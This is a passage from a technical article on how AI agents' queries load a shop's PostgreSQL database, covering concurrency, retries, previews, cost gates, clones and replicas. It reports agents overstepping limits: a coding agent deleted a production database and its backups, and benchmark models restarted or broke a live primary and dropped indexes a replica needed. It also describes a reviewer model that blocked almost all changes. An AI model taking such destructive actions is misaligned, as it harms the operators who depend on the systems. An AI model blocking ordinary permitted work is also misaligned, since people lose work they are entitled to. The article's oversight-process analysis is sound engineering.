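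Giurgiu and Nidd (*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, 2025) expect hundreds of simultaneous exploratory queries to contend for locks on PostgreSQL's catalog, which stores table definitions. Ordinary catalog reads take only weak locks, so any delay is more likely to come from the shared lock table.

Developers also have a reason to run several attempts at once. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had two small models, including GPT-4o-mini from 2024, translate questions from the BIRD collection into SQL. Allowing more attempts or more steps raised the success rate by 14–70%. The researchers then split the query plans from 50 independent GPT-4o-mini attempts at each question into pieces, and often fewer than 10–20% of the pieces were distinct. PostgreSQL doesn't cache query results, so it would repeat the same work, although later attempts would probably find the data in memory.

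Newer models need a similar number of calls. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, tested three models from the first half of 2026, all of which have successors by now, on 104 questions that each involved at least two databases:

| Model | Average database calls per attempt | On its hardest question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 33.4 |
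| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 38.5 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's, because one call can be a script that sends many SQL statements. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and worked out the answer. The models also had descriptions of the databases and hints about faults in the data. Without either, they made three to nine more tool calls per attempt.

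The peak number of simultaneous queries matters more to a connection pool than the average. All three models made parallel calls in fewer than 10% of their turns, but GPT-5.5 sent up to 16 at once and Gemini up to 100. If those were all database queries, a single agent could use every connection in the shop's pool.

### Thirty agents at once

Suppose 30 agents each send the shop's database 13 queries in five minutes. That is 390 queries in 300 seconds, or 1.3 per second. The average number running at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At 20 seconds per query, about as long as it takes to read `orders` from disk, that gives:

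1.3 per second × 20 seconds = 26

The result is only as accurate as the guess about query duration. If most queries are quick lookups and the average is one second, only one or two run at a time.

If all 26 queries resembled the report on repeat purchases and each used its full allowance of 448 MB, they would need 11.6 GB. By default, PostgreSQL runs at most eight parallel workers across the server, which could add 3.6 GB. With `work_mem` at its default of 4 MB, the same processes would stay under 1 GB but write more to temporary files. If each query wrote 5 GB of these files, all 26 would use 130 GB of disk.

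The agents also hold 26 connections. If they share the shop's pool of 100, that leaves 74 for everyone else. The shop sends 200 queries per second to `orders`. If each takes 50 milliseconds, they need 10 connections (200 × 0.05), but if each takes 370 milliseconds, they need all 74. A busy disk can easily slow them that much. Customers then wait for a connection as they did behind the schema change, but this time there is no lock for an administrator to find.

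Queries that take 20 seconds alone may take much longer when they run together. If 26 queries each had to read 8 GB in 20 seconds, they would need 10.4 GB per second from a disk that delivers 0.4 GB per second. PostgreSQL can reduce this load by letting scans of the same large table share reads. A new scan starts at the current scan's position and later reads the part it skipped. This doesn't help queries that scan different tables or compete for the processor.

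An agent that waits for each answer has at most one query running, though, so 30 agents can't have more than 30 running at once. They are already close to that limit, since each agent's 13 queries of 20 seconds take up 260 of the 300 seconds. If the server slows down, these agents send queries less often. The limit no longer applies if they send queries in parallel, or if queries keep running after the agents have stopped waiting.

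Cockroach Labs' *Scaling AI Agents* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which PostgreSQL began to lose throughput between 700 and 1,000 simulated agents and completed about 57 operations per second at 5,000. This is weak evidence for a shop like this one because Cockroach Labs sells a competing database, the simulated agents booked flights as well as searching for them, and no language model took part. The test also let PostgreSQL accept up to 5,000 connections, whereas most administrators would put a much smaller connection pool in front of it.

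### Retries and abandoned queries

If a tool server stops waiting for a query after 30 seconds, PostgreSQL may well keep running it. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't check whether the client is still connected while a query runs, and detects a disconnection only when it tries to send data. A count or a large sort sends nothing until most of the work is done, so it can run for minutes after the client has disconnected. MCP has a message for canceling a request, but it helps only if the tool server passes the cancellation on to the database.

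The model, meanwhile, receives an error and tries again. Developers are usually careful about retrying a payment, which could charge the customer twice, but retrying a read seems harmless. If the query needs three minutes and the agent retries after each 30-second timeout, six copies will be running after three minutes. The agent won't get an answer unless the earlier copies have brought enough data into memory for a later one to finish within 30 seconds. More often, the copies will slow each other down and their number will keep rising.

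If all 30 agents do this, their 180 queries would need 180 connections. PostgreSQL accepts 100 by default, so it starts to refuse new ones, including the checkout's. Restarting the tool server may not help, because PostgreSQL may not detect that the server has disconnected.

Overpass is a free service for querying OpenStreetMap's data. In the forum discussion *Overpass API performance issues*, the operator of its public servers reported a high number of rejected requests over several weeks. The operator blamed some of the load on retries, presuming that more people's programs were retrying after an error. The operator asked users to wait at least 30 seconds after a rejection and began to ban repeat offenders sooner. Before retrying, an agent's tool server should also wait and make sure that the previous attempt has stopped.

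### The record of incidents

The well-known accidents with agents and databases are deletions. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all its backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was down for 30 hours and lost reservations and customer records.

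First-hand reports of an outage caused by an agent's reads are very hard to find, and there may not be any. This is only weak evidence that such outages don't happen. A deletion leaves data missing, so someone will look for the cause. A heavy read may be over before anyone investigates, as Buildkite's reporting query was, and if the agent uses the application's account, its queries look like the application's own. Companies also have little reason to publish a report about a temporary slowdown.

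Operators of public query services have published more, because anyone can send them queries and many people notice when they fail. Wikidata, the database of facts behind much of Wikipedia, has such a service. On May 7, 2026, scrapers, which are programs that collect data in bulk, began to overload it. Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes how the problem spread. Many users' queries timed out. The service also rejected requests from the Wikimedia program that updates its data, so the data fell behind. The delay triggered a Wikidata safeguard, which began to throttle requests to wikidata.org, a separate system from the query service.

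Wikimedia's engineers limited the most aggressive clients that Friday, using a sample of one in every 128 web requests to identify them, but the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday, they checked the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they restricted it, timeouts returned to normal. Wikimedia doesn't say who ran the scrapers or whether AI was involved. The cause of an earlier overload, described in Wikimedia's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), is even less certain. The engineers found no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools. They banned one client that seemed to send only malformed queries, but the load had already passed, so they couldn't tell whether the ban helped.

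Smaller services can struggle at modest request rates. Pratt Institute describes disguised bots that sent nearly a million requests a day to a database run by its Semantic Lab. That averages about 12 per second, which can overwhelm a small research server if the requests are resource-intensive.

Taelman and Crum's *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?* (2026) tested three example queries that combine data from several public services and used to work. All three now fail within a second, after 30 to 116 requests, because the services now limit how many they accept. DBpedia, for example, allows 50 requests per second from one address. Taelman and Crum attribute the new limits to crawlers that collect data for AI models, but add that someone still has to ask the operators whether this is the main reason. A crawler that copies a whole database is also different from an agent that sends a dozen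 queries to answer a question.

Overpass has the clearest connection to AI, though the connection is mostly indirect. The operator first responded to the overload by limiting each user to one script with no parallel runs, and later banned several platforms that host AI-generated apps. In a later post, the operator wrote that no single heavy user stood out among the very many small apps and websites. The worst offender was one or more people using networks of hijacked computers to copy map data on a massive scale. AI may therefore have added to the load mainly by helping more people build apps that query the service, rather than through agents querying it directly.

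At least one developer expects AI agents to query servers directly. *LLM guidance for Overpass* announces a default notice for a packaged version of the software, stating that the server is not for AI agents and that heavy users should run their own copy. Operators still need a limit for agents that don't read the notice.

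## Preview a query and know what the preview misses

A tool server can check a query before letting an agent run it. From least to most effort, it can read the SQL text, ask PostgreSQL for the query plan, run the query in a transaction and roll it back, or run it on a clone, a separate copy of the database that no live service uses. Each check misses something that could hurt the shop. Running the query and rolling it back is the easiest to misjudge because it sounds like a test but puts the query's full load on the live server.

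### Reading the SQL text

A reviewer or a simple program can read a query's text without touching the database and spot an UPDATE in a WITH clause, a FOR UPDATE, a call to `nextval()` or a join with no condition.

Yi (2026), in *A Fail-Fast PostgreSQL Migration Preflight for CI*, recommends checking the SQL text of schema changes for strong evidence of a problem, such as an index build that blocks writes. Yi adds that this check can't establish whether a change is safe, because the text doesn't include the table's size, its traffic, the open transactions or the distribution of its values.

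The text of a read-only query may not show how much data it reads or whether it changes anything. `SELECT count(*) FROM orders` and `SELECT count(*) FROM currencies` differ by one word, but the first reads 8 GB and the second perhaps a single page. `SELECT * FROM refunds_this_week` also looks harmless, but the view calls a function that adds a row to a log. A text check is much more useful after the audit of functions and views, because the reviewer then has a list of names to look for.

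### Asking for the query plan

If a query starts with EXPLAIN, PostgreSQL prints the plan it would use and doesn't run the query. Here is a plan for counting damaged goods, with parallel workers turned off to keep it short:

```
EXPLAIN SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE refund_reason = 'damaged';

 Aggregate  (cost=1500500.00..1500500.01 rows=1 width=8)
   ->  Seq Scan on orders  (cost=0.00..1500000.00 rows=200000 width=0)
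         Filter: (refund_reason = 'damaged'::text)
```

PostgreSQL would start at the most indented step. It would read the whole table in order (a "Seq Scan"), keep the rows that pass the filter and then count them. The first cost on each line is an estimate of the work needed before that step can return a row, and the second is an estimate of the total work, including the steps below it. `rows` is the number of rows PostgreSQL expects the step to return, not the number it has to read, and `width` is the average size of those returned rows in bytes.

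Costs are in arbitrary units. By convention, reading one page in sequence costs 1. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* works through the formula on a small table, and for the shop's million pages and 40 million rows it gives:

1,000,000 × 1 + 40,000,000 × 0.01 + 40,000,000 × 0.0025 = 1,500,000

The second term is for processing each row and the third is for checking the filter. The formula doesn't convert the total to seconds. The query might take 20 seconds if the table is on disk and about half that if it is in memory, and the estimate would be the same whether the server is quiet or busy.

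A plan is good at exposing large mistakes. If the agent forgets the join condition between `orders` and a `customers` table of two million rows, PostgreSQL has to consider 80 trillion pairs, and the estimated cost passes 1 trillion. A plan also shows the tables behind a view. It includes a "LockRows" step if the query uses FOR UPDATE, and an "Update on orders" step if a WITH clause updates that table.

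EXPLAIN takes the same table locks as the query, so it can get stuck behind a waiting ALTER TABLE. A tool server should set a lock timeout for EXPLAIN as well as for the query. The plan doesn't show other sessions' locks, the server's current load, the state of the connection pool or the size of any temporary files.

### Functions in a plan

PostgreSQL can't look inside most functions when it estimates a cost. This is the plan for the function that counts refunds and logs each request:

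```
EXPLAIN SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23');

 Result  (cost=0.00..0.26 rows=1 width=8)
```

The estimated cost of 0.26 is a default guess of 0.25 for the function plus 0.01 for returning one row. If `refunded_at` has no index, the count inside the function reads the whole table, which should have an estimated cost of about 1.5 million. The preview also omits the INSERT.

EXPLAIN can also run some functions. If a developer has labeled a function IMMUTABLE or STABLE, PostgreSQL may call it during planning to compute a constant or improve an estimate. An agent that uses a STABLE wrapper around `refund_total()` in a WHERE clause could add a row to the log just by asking for the plan. MySQL has a similar problem when a subquery in the FROM clause calls a function that writes. Oracle's `EXPLAIN PLAN` always writes, because it saves its output in a table, normally a temporary one.

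### How wrong the row counts can be

Most of the uncertainty in a cost estimate comes from the row-count estimates. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) quotes the IBM researcher Guy Lohman, in whose experience the cost formula adds an error of at most 30% for a given row count, while the row count can easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

One cause is that PostgreSQL normally treats conditions on different columns as unrelated. Suppose one order in 1,000 is for a certain shampoo, and exactly those orders have the refund reason "leaked". For a query that asks for both, PostgreSQL multiplies the two fractions:

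40,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 40

The query actually matches 40,000 orders. If it then looks up the customer, parcel and payment for each one, it does a thousand times the expected work. An administrator can have PostgreSQL collect statistics on the two columns together, but someone first has to notice that they are related.

Joins make errors in the estimated row counts larger. In 2015, Leis and colleagues built a benchmark of 113 queries on IMDb's film data and found that estimates for queries joining many tables were routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more in every database they tested. On PostgreSQL 9.4, bad estimates kept about a tenth of the queries from finishing in a reasonable time.

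More recent versions still have the problem. Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke-Card*, ran the same benchmark on PostgreSQL 18, along with a harder set of 30 queries. They compared the estimated and true row counts for every part of every query:

| How far off the estimate was | Original benchmark | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the estimates, by at least | 190 times | 530 times |
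| The worst tenth, by at least | 33,700 times | 83,000 times |
| The worst twentieth, by at least | 132,000 times | 590,000 times |

The plans were much better than you would expect from these figures. On the original benchmark, the queries took 202 seconds in total, less than twice as long as when the researchers gave PostgreSQL the true row counts. On the harder set, they took a little over four times as long as with the true counts. PostgreSQL can choose a reasonable plan from bad row estimates if the alternatives look even worse. The benchmarks are also deliberately difficult, and Leis and colleagues don't claim that theirs is typical of real workloads. PostgreSQL's estimates will usually be far better for an agent's lookup in a single table.

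### A cost threshold as a gate

A tool server can request each plan in JSON, read the total cost and refuse any query above a limit. SQL Server has a setting that does this, and an extension called `pg_plan_filter` adds one to PostgreSQL. With a limit of 1 million, the shop would get these results:

| Query | Estimated cost | What it does | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the damaged goods | 1,500,500 | reads 8 GB and returns one number | refuses |
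| `SELECT * FROM orders` | 1,400,000 | reads 8 GB and returns all of it | refuses |
| Join `orders` and `customers` with no condition | over 1 trillion | would run for days or longer | refuses |
| `SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23')` | 0.26 | reads 8 GB and adds a log row | allows |
| `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE refund_reason = 'damaged' LIMIT 10` | 75 | may read nearly all of the 8 GB | allows |

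The count is a false alarm, since the manager has a good reason to ask for it and one 20-second scan is tolerable. Raising the limit to 1.6 million would allow the count, but it would also allow `SELECT * FROM orders`, which has a lower estimated cost. PostgreSQL's estimate leaves out the work of converting and sending the rows because that work is the same for every plan. A second check on rows times width would catch the `SELECT *` query, because 40 million rows of 200 bytes make 8 GB.

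The last query passes because of its LIMIT. PostgreSQL estimates that there are 200,000 damaged orders and assumes they are spread evenly through the table. It therefore calculates that it will find ten after reading 1/20,000 of the table, and divides its cost estimate by 20,000. If the shop only began recording this reason last month, the matching rows are probably near the end of the table, and PostgreSQL may read almost all of it to find them.

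The errors can go in either direction. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) measured a simpler set of queries on the film data and found that PostgreSQL underestimated more than 80% of the parts with two joins and more than 98% of those with four. Its remedy was to multiply the estimates by the average error for that number of joins. But Leis and colleagues found that on another benchmark, SQLStorm, estimates become too high as queries join more tables. The same correction could therefore help the gate catch bad queries in one database but make it refuse good ones in another.

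PostgreSQL's cost formula also has no obvious replacement. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) tested machine-learning models that predict a plan's cost, and PostgreSQL's formula picked plans closer to the best available than those models did.

The estimates also change slightly whenever PostgreSQL collects new statistics, because it samples the table at random, so a query near the limit may pass one day and fail the next. A cost limit is still useful if it is high enough to stop only absurd queries, such as the join with no condition. The shop needs a time limit for the rest.

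Liu and colleagues propose that databases return a query's estimated cost before running it, with a suggestion for narrowing it, such as looking at California instead of the whole country. An agent that receives only an error when its query is refused may keep rewording the query until one version passes.

### EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the query

EXPLAIN ANALYZE is much less safe than plain EXPLAIN because it executes the statement. It discards the rows and prints the plan with actual row counts and times instead of only estimates. PostgreSQL's manual page *EXPLAIN* warns that side effects "will happen as usual". A report that would exhaust the disk when run normally will also exhaust it under EXPLAIN ANALYZE.

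EXPLAIN ANALYZE executes the query, so an agent that uses it to check a query first can put more load on the database than one that skips the check. If the agent runs it on a 20-second query, finds the time acceptable and then runs the query itself, the database does the scan twice. Collecting the times can also make the first run significantly slower than a normal one, particularly on machines where reading the clock is slow. Turning off the TIMING option avoids most of that slowdown.

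The output is very useful in a place where the load does no harm:

```sql
EXPLAIN (ANALYZE, BUFFERS, WAL, SERIALIZE)
SELECT c.email, count(*)
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
GROUP BY c.email;
```

BUFFERS adds the number of pages the query read, changed in memory and wrote to temporary files. Each page is 8 kB, so 600,000 temporary pages take up about 5 GB. WAL adds the amount of log the query produced. SERIALIZE includes converting the rows into the form the client receives, but PostgreSQL still doesn't send them, so network time is missing.

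### Running the query and rolling it back

For statements that change data, PostgreSQL's manual suggests putting EXPLAIN ANALYZE between BEGIN and ROLLBACK. The same pattern works without EXPLAIN, and it can expose a write that no plan would show:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23');
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
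ROLLBACK;
```

The second SELECT lists the tables in which the transaction has inserted, updated or deleted rows, so it returns `report_log` with one insert. It misses writes on other servers. It also misses writes by any trigger that PostgreSQL defers until commit, because the transaction rolls back before those triggers run.

ROLLBACK undoes changes to rows, but the query has already competed with the checkout for resources and made customers wait for locks. ROLLBACK also doesn't return used sequence numbers, release session-level advisory locks or undo web requests. If the query updated a million orders, the rollback leaves a million dead row versions in the table.

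PostgreSQL rolls back quickly because the old row versions are still in place. MySQL and Oracle have to reverse the changes one by one, which can take as long as making them.

A READ ONLY transaction is a better test if you only need to know whether a query changes rows. PostgreSQL stops with an error at the first disallowed command, before the query can update a million orders. Any work done before the error still puts load on the database, so neither kind of transaction is a useful preview on a production database when the query's main danger is load.

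### Rehearsing on a clone

The shop can restore last night's backup on a separate machine and have the agent run its report on repeat purchases there. The reviewer can then measure the running time, temporary files, locks and any writes without affecting customers. If the storage lets a clone share unchanged data with the original copy, making another clone takes seconds, even for a large database. Liu and colleagues expect agents to use such copies heavily, for example to try many ways of finding a new crew for a delayed flight and discard all but one.

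The clone has to be about as large as production. PostgreSQL's manual warns against applying results from a "toy-sized table" to a large one, because the planner may choose a different plan. For example, PostgreSQL will nearly always read all of a one-page table, even if there is a suitable index. The change behind the MIT Learn outage had passed its tests on systems with much less data.

Even a full-size clone usually has little other activity. Dead row versions don't pile up there during a four-hour report, because nobody is updating orders, and the report blocks a schema change only if a developer happens to be making one. If the shop made the clone by exporting and reloading the data, the tables are also more compact than the originals, so scans may be faster.

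A clone may also connect to live outside systems, because it contains the same functions and foreign tables as production, often with the same passwords. A query that contacts the payment provider from production will contact it from the clone too, and a read of `parcels` may still reach the warehouse's live database. The shop should block the clone's outgoing connections and replace those passwords.

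If a read-only query succeeds on a copy of the database, it has already returned the answer as of the time the copy was made. If a manager wants last month's refunds, there may be no need to run the query on production afterwards.

### PGAIBench

The most detailed recent test of clone rehearsal with AI models is PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA*, published on November 23, 2026. It covers database changes rather than reads, but many of the blind spots are the same. PostgresAI gave frontier models administrative tasks on live PostgreSQL 18.7 clusters, each with a primary and a standby (a replica that can take over from the primary), while other sessions kept the servers busy.

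Models acting alone caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it ignored an unstated requirement that the server not restart. Three of those attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because they exceeded a threshold the model had set for itself.

PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through a process with three separate roles. One model proposes a change but can't write to production. A program with no language model rehearses the change on a two-node clone. Another model reviews the evidence, and the program applies only the changes that this second model approves. The rehearsal and review blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. PostgresAI describes those 378 as "safe or unclassified", so some approvals may have been wrong.

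Two of the failures are more informative than these totals:

- **A fast test on a small table.** GLM-5.3, as the reviewer, approved a `SET NOT NULL`, which forbids empty values in a column. PostgreSQL normally has to check every row while holding a lock that blocks all other access. On the compact test table this was quick, so the evidence looked good. On the shop's `orders` it could take 20 seconds, long enough to use up the connection pool.
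- **An index that looked unused.** Grok 4.7 dropped indexes that had no recorded use on the primary. PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, and a read replica was relying on them. The replica copied the deletion and its queries became drastically slower. A check of the primary alone found nothing wrong.

Evidence from the clone removed false alarms for most reviewing models, but Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything. An idle copy can also hide problems. In PostgresAI's example, a function that creates a temporary table passes when the server has no idle sessions, but sessions start to wait for each other when it has thousands of idle connections.

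The success rate deserves less weight than the failures. It is based on only thirteen harms, several of which apparently came from one model repeating one task. The retrospective replay used those same cases, so it doesn't establish how well the process would handle new ones. The author, Nikolay Samokhvalov, is also the founder and chief executive of PostgresAI, which sells rehearsals of database changes on a full copy of a customer's data. His commercial interest is a reason to doubt a favorable percentage, but hardly to doubt two cases in which his company's own approach can go wrong.

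### Effects and previews for the shop

The rollback column shows what happens on the production server during the preview. The other columns show what a reviewer would learn, assuming the clone is full-size and has no other users.

| Effect | SQL text | EXPLAIN | Run and roll back | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPDATE in a WITH clause | visible | visible | happens until ROLLBACK | visible |
| Log row from `refund_total()` | only the function's name | hidden | happens until ROLLBACK | visible |
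| Order numbers from `nextval()` | visible, unless in a function or view | call visible with VERBOSE, unless in a function | uses them up | visible in the clone's counter |
| Row locks from FOR UPDATE | visible | visible | holds them until ROLLBACK | locks visible, waiting customers not |
| Customers stuck behind a schema change | hidden | hidden | can happen | hidden |
| 20-second scan of `orders` | hidden | rough estimate of the work | takes 20 seconds | visible, though the time may differ |
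| Temporary files | hidden | hidden | fill the production disk | visible |
| Dead row versions kept by a four-hour report | hidden | hidden | accumulate for four hours | hidden |
| Customers' pages pushed out of memory | hidden | only the expected size of the scan | happens and stays | pages read visible, slowdown not |
| Request to the payment provider | only the function's name | hidden | goes out and stays | goes out, unless the shop blocks it |
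| Connection pool used up by 30 agents | hidden | hidden | takes one more connection | hidden |

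## Choose the server the query runs on

A harmful query that goes unnoticed in every preview does much less damage on a server that the checkout doesn't use. The shop can run the query on its primary, either of two kinds of replica, a clone or a data warehouse, which is a separate database for analysis that the shop loads from production. A branch is a clone that shares unchanged data with its source.

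| Server | Freshness | Extra cost | Private data | What a bad query can still harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | current | none | everything the role may read | the checkout |
| Replica shared with the application | usually milliseconds behind | none, if the shop already has one | same as the primary | pages that read from the replica, sometimes the primary |
| Replica reserved for analysis | seconds or minutes behind | a second server with a full copy of the data | same as the primary | other analysts, sometimes the primary |
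| Clone or branch | fixed when the shop makes it | a server while it runs, plus storage | same as the primary, unless the shop masks it | other users of the copy, outside systems it can reach |
| Warehouse | minutes to a day behind | another system and a loading job | only what the shop loads | other analysts, the bill |

### What a replica refuses

A PostgreSQL replica answers queries while it replays the primary's write-ahead log. Every session on it is read-only, and clients can't change that. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, the replica rejects `nextval()`, locking reads and even temporary tables, so it is stricter than a read-only transaction on the primary.

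*Protect Production SQL Databases from AI/LLM Agentic SQL Query Risks* (2026), by the security consultancy Rietta, recommends replicas for AI agents and calls them the only "100% guarantee against data destruction". That is nearly right for the rows the replica holds. It also claims that nothing an agent does on the replica can affect the production database, but that depends on the replica's settings.

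The replica also gets its roles and indexes from the primary. An administrator has to create the agent's role on the primary, so the agent can log in there with the same password unless the primary's connection rules reject it. The shop can't add an index to the replica alone to speed up the agent's reports.

### Why long queries and incoming changes conflict

When a report runs on the primary, vacuum keeps the row versions the report needs, and an ALTER TABLE waits for the report to finish. The primary normally has no information about queries on a replica, so vacuum and ALTER TABLE go ahead even if a report is still running there. The replica then receives a log record that removes rows its report is still using. The replica has to apply every change in order, so it can either delay this change and everything after it, or cancel the report.

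Cleaning up old row versions is the most common cause of conflicts with queries on a replica. Even a SELECT on the primary can lead to a conflict, because it may prune a page and log the removal. Vacuum can also cause one without removing anything, by marking a page all-visible when the replica's query can't yet see some of the rows on that page.

PostgreSQL's *Replication* lists the settings that decide what happens. All four belong in the replica's configuration:

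| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `max_standby_streaming_delay` | 30 seconds | how long changes may wait before PostgreSQL cancels the queries in their way; -1 means forever |
| `max_standby_archive_delay` | 30 seconds | the same, when the replica reads the log from an archive |
| `hot_standby_feedback` | off | reports the replica's oldest snapshot to the primary |
| `wal_receiver_status_interval` | 10 seconds | the shortest time between those reports |

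### A ten-minute query under each choice

Suppose the agent starts a ten-minute report on the replica at 12:00. At 12:02, vacuum on the primary removes old versions of some orders that the report still needs, and the log record of the removal reaches the replica almost immediately.

With the default settings, the PostgreSQL replica stops applying changes at 12:02:00, waits 30 seconds, and cancels the query with the error "canceling statement due to conflict with recovery". The agent loses two and a half minutes of work. A retry may succeed, because the conflict depends on which changes arrive. But if vacuum cleans up `orders` every few minutes, a ten-minute query may never finish.

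The administrator can instead delay the changes by raising the limit to 15 minutes. The report finishes at 12:10, but until then everyone using the replica sees the shop as it was at 12:02. A customer who ordered at 12:03 can't find the order. At 5,000 updates per second, the replica then has 2.4 million updates to apply.

PostgreSQL counts the 15 minutes from when the replica received the change, not from when each query starts. If a second ten-minute report starts at 12:09, it needs the same old row versions, so the changes still can't go ahead at 12:10. PostgreSQL cancels that report at 12:17, after only eight minutes. With a limit of -1, a steady series of overlapping reports could hold up the changes indefinitely. The AWS support page *How do I resolve replication lag in my Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL* warns that the log files waiting for the replica can then take up a lot of storage on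 the source server.

The third choice is to turn on `hot_standby_feedback`, which reports the replica's snapshot to the primary. Vacuum then leaves the old row versions in place at 12:02, the report finishes, and the replica stays up to date. By 12:10, the primary has accumulated up to 3 million dead row versions, or about 600 MB at 200 bytes each. It would have kept the same versions if the report had run there, since vacuum can't remove versions that an old snapshot might need, but using the replica moves the report's reading and sorting to another machine.

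Feedback prevents only conflicts caused by clean-up. If a developer adds a column to `orders` at 12:05, PostgreSQL still cancels the report at 12:05:30. With feedback on, a forgotten REPEATABLE READ transaction on the replica also harms the primary's tables as much as one on the primary would.

`hot_standby_feedback` may cause trouble even when no query is running. In *Async standby lag + physical slot + hot_standby_feedback=on appeared to degrade primary performance*, Priya V (2026) described a replica that used this setting with a replication slot and had fallen about 400 GB behind. Queries on the primary slowed down, then recovered over one to two hours after the team removed the replica. Priya V suspected that an old snapshot recorded in the slot had held back vacuum, but hadn't confirmed it.

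The manual recommends a short delay for a replica that has to take over if the primary fails, and a long one for a replica that runs reports. One server can't have both, which is the best argument for reserving a replica for analysis. postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings, advises turning feedback off on a replica that runs long reports and may lag. For the shop's agents, I'd put the rule in numbers: feedback off, and a delay somewhat longer than the longest query the shop allows. This view shows whether the settings work, by counting canceled queries by cause:

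```sql
SELECT datname, confl_snapshot, confl_lock, confl_bufferpin
FROM pg_stat_database_conflicts;
```

### Waiting for a recent change

Even a healthy replica can be too far behind the primary to answer some questions correctly. Suppose the manager approves a refund and immediately asks the agent to confirm it. If the agent's query reaches the replica before the change does, the agent will answer that there was no refund.

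incident.io, which makes software for handling outages, had this problem when it moved most of its reads to a replica. Larsson (2026), in *Don't add a read replica until you've read this*, reports that between 0.1% and 0.5% of background tasks started before their data had arrived. The company began to attach the primary's current log position to each task, so that the program running it could check whether the replica had reached that point. PostgreSQL 19 has a command for this:

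```sql
-- on the primary, after the refund
SELECT pg_current_wal_insert_lsn();   -- returns 5A/1C30EE20

-- on the replica, before the agent's query
WAIT FOR LSN '5A/1C30EE20' WITH (TIMEOUT '5s');
```

If the replica doesn't catch up within five seconds, the command fails and the tool server can tell the agent that the data is too old. PostgreSQL's *WAIT FOR* notes that the command doesn't work inside a REPEATABLE READ transaction, so the tool server has to run it before opening one.

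### What a replica does not solve

More than 60% of incident.io's read queries now go to its replica. An agent's heavy query on a replica like that competes with customers' queries for the disk and processor, just as it would on the primary. It can also add load to the primary, because incident.io sends a user's requests there when the replica hasn't caught up with that user's last change. This normally affects about 0.01% of requests, but a report that delayed changes on the replica for eight minutes could send many more to the primary. Larsson warns that with enough total load, the primary might not cope if the replica failed and all its queries moved over.

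**Commits that wait for the replica.** Some companies configure PostgreSQL so that a commit on the primary waits until a replica has applied it. If the agent's query stops that replica from applying changes promptly, every checkout waits too. Agents should never run queries on such a replica.

**Failover.** If the primary fails while the agent's report is running, the shop may promote the replica and send all its checkouts to a machine that is already busy. PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions connected during the switch, and they can then start read/write transactions, so the agent still needs a SELECT-only role. Slack's *The Query Strikes Again* describes an incident in October 2022 in which a job that removed many users overloaded one of its MySQL primaries until it ran out of memory. Slack's automation promoted a replica, which also ran out of memory, and the cycle repeated. The cause was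 a flood of writes, but a replica already short of memory because of reports would be no better able to take over.

**Shared storage.** In Amazon Aurora, a cloud database compatible with PostgreSQL, the primary and up to 15 readers use one copy of the data. AWS's *Manage long-running read queries on Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL-Compatible Edition* says that changes on a reader can wait for at most 30 seconds, so the ten-minute report can't rely on a long delay. In its test, a query that normally took 72 seconds was running on a reader when someone dropped an index on the primary. Aurora canceled the query after 14 seconds, the test's limit. If a reader falls more than 60 seconds behind, Aurora restarts it, which disconnects everyone using it. pganalyze, which makes a PostgreSQL monitoring tool, says Aurora has feedback turned on, so queries on its readers can leave dead row versions on the primary.

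**Functions that reach other systems.** A replica's restrictions cover only its own data. An agent allowed to call `dblink`, or a function that sends web requests, can still change data elsewhere.

### Clones and branches

A query on a separate clone can't delay a replica or hold back vacuum on the primary. Creating a clone used to require copying all the data. Amazon's standard PostgreSQL service, RDS, still requires restoring a snapshot or exporting the data, and each copy has its own storage.

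Copy-on-write storage avoids most of that. In an AWS example, cloning a four-page Aurora database copies no pages, and the clone uses the same four pages as the original. If either database later changes page 2, Aurora stores two versions of that page, and the databases still share the other three. At Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, a branch has its own processor, memory and connection address. It therefore also has its own locks and connections, so the agent can't use up the checkout's connections.

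A branch and its parent share a storage system. Neon says that creating a branch adds no load to its parent, and Databricks, which offers similar branches, says the same about production. Both statements are about creating a branch, not querying it, so a shop that plans to run 30 scans of `orders` on a branch should measure the primary's disk response times during the scans.

Branches can be cheap. Neon's comparison of providers, checked in September, lists Supabase branches from $0.01344 per hour, or just under $10 a month. But providers may limit how many branches a customer can have. In *BranchBench*, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that each try out changes on their own branches, and reached the limit of 20 live branches on Neon's highest subscription tier. One workload also used 4 GB of extra storage because filling in new columns rewrote many shared pages. Read-only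 agents rewrite very little, and several can share a branch.

### When the copy gives a wrong answer

A branch stops following production as soon as it exists. Suppose the shop makes one at midnight, and at 3 p.m. the manager asks for the refunds of the last 24 hours:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE refunded_at >= now() - interval '24 hours';
```

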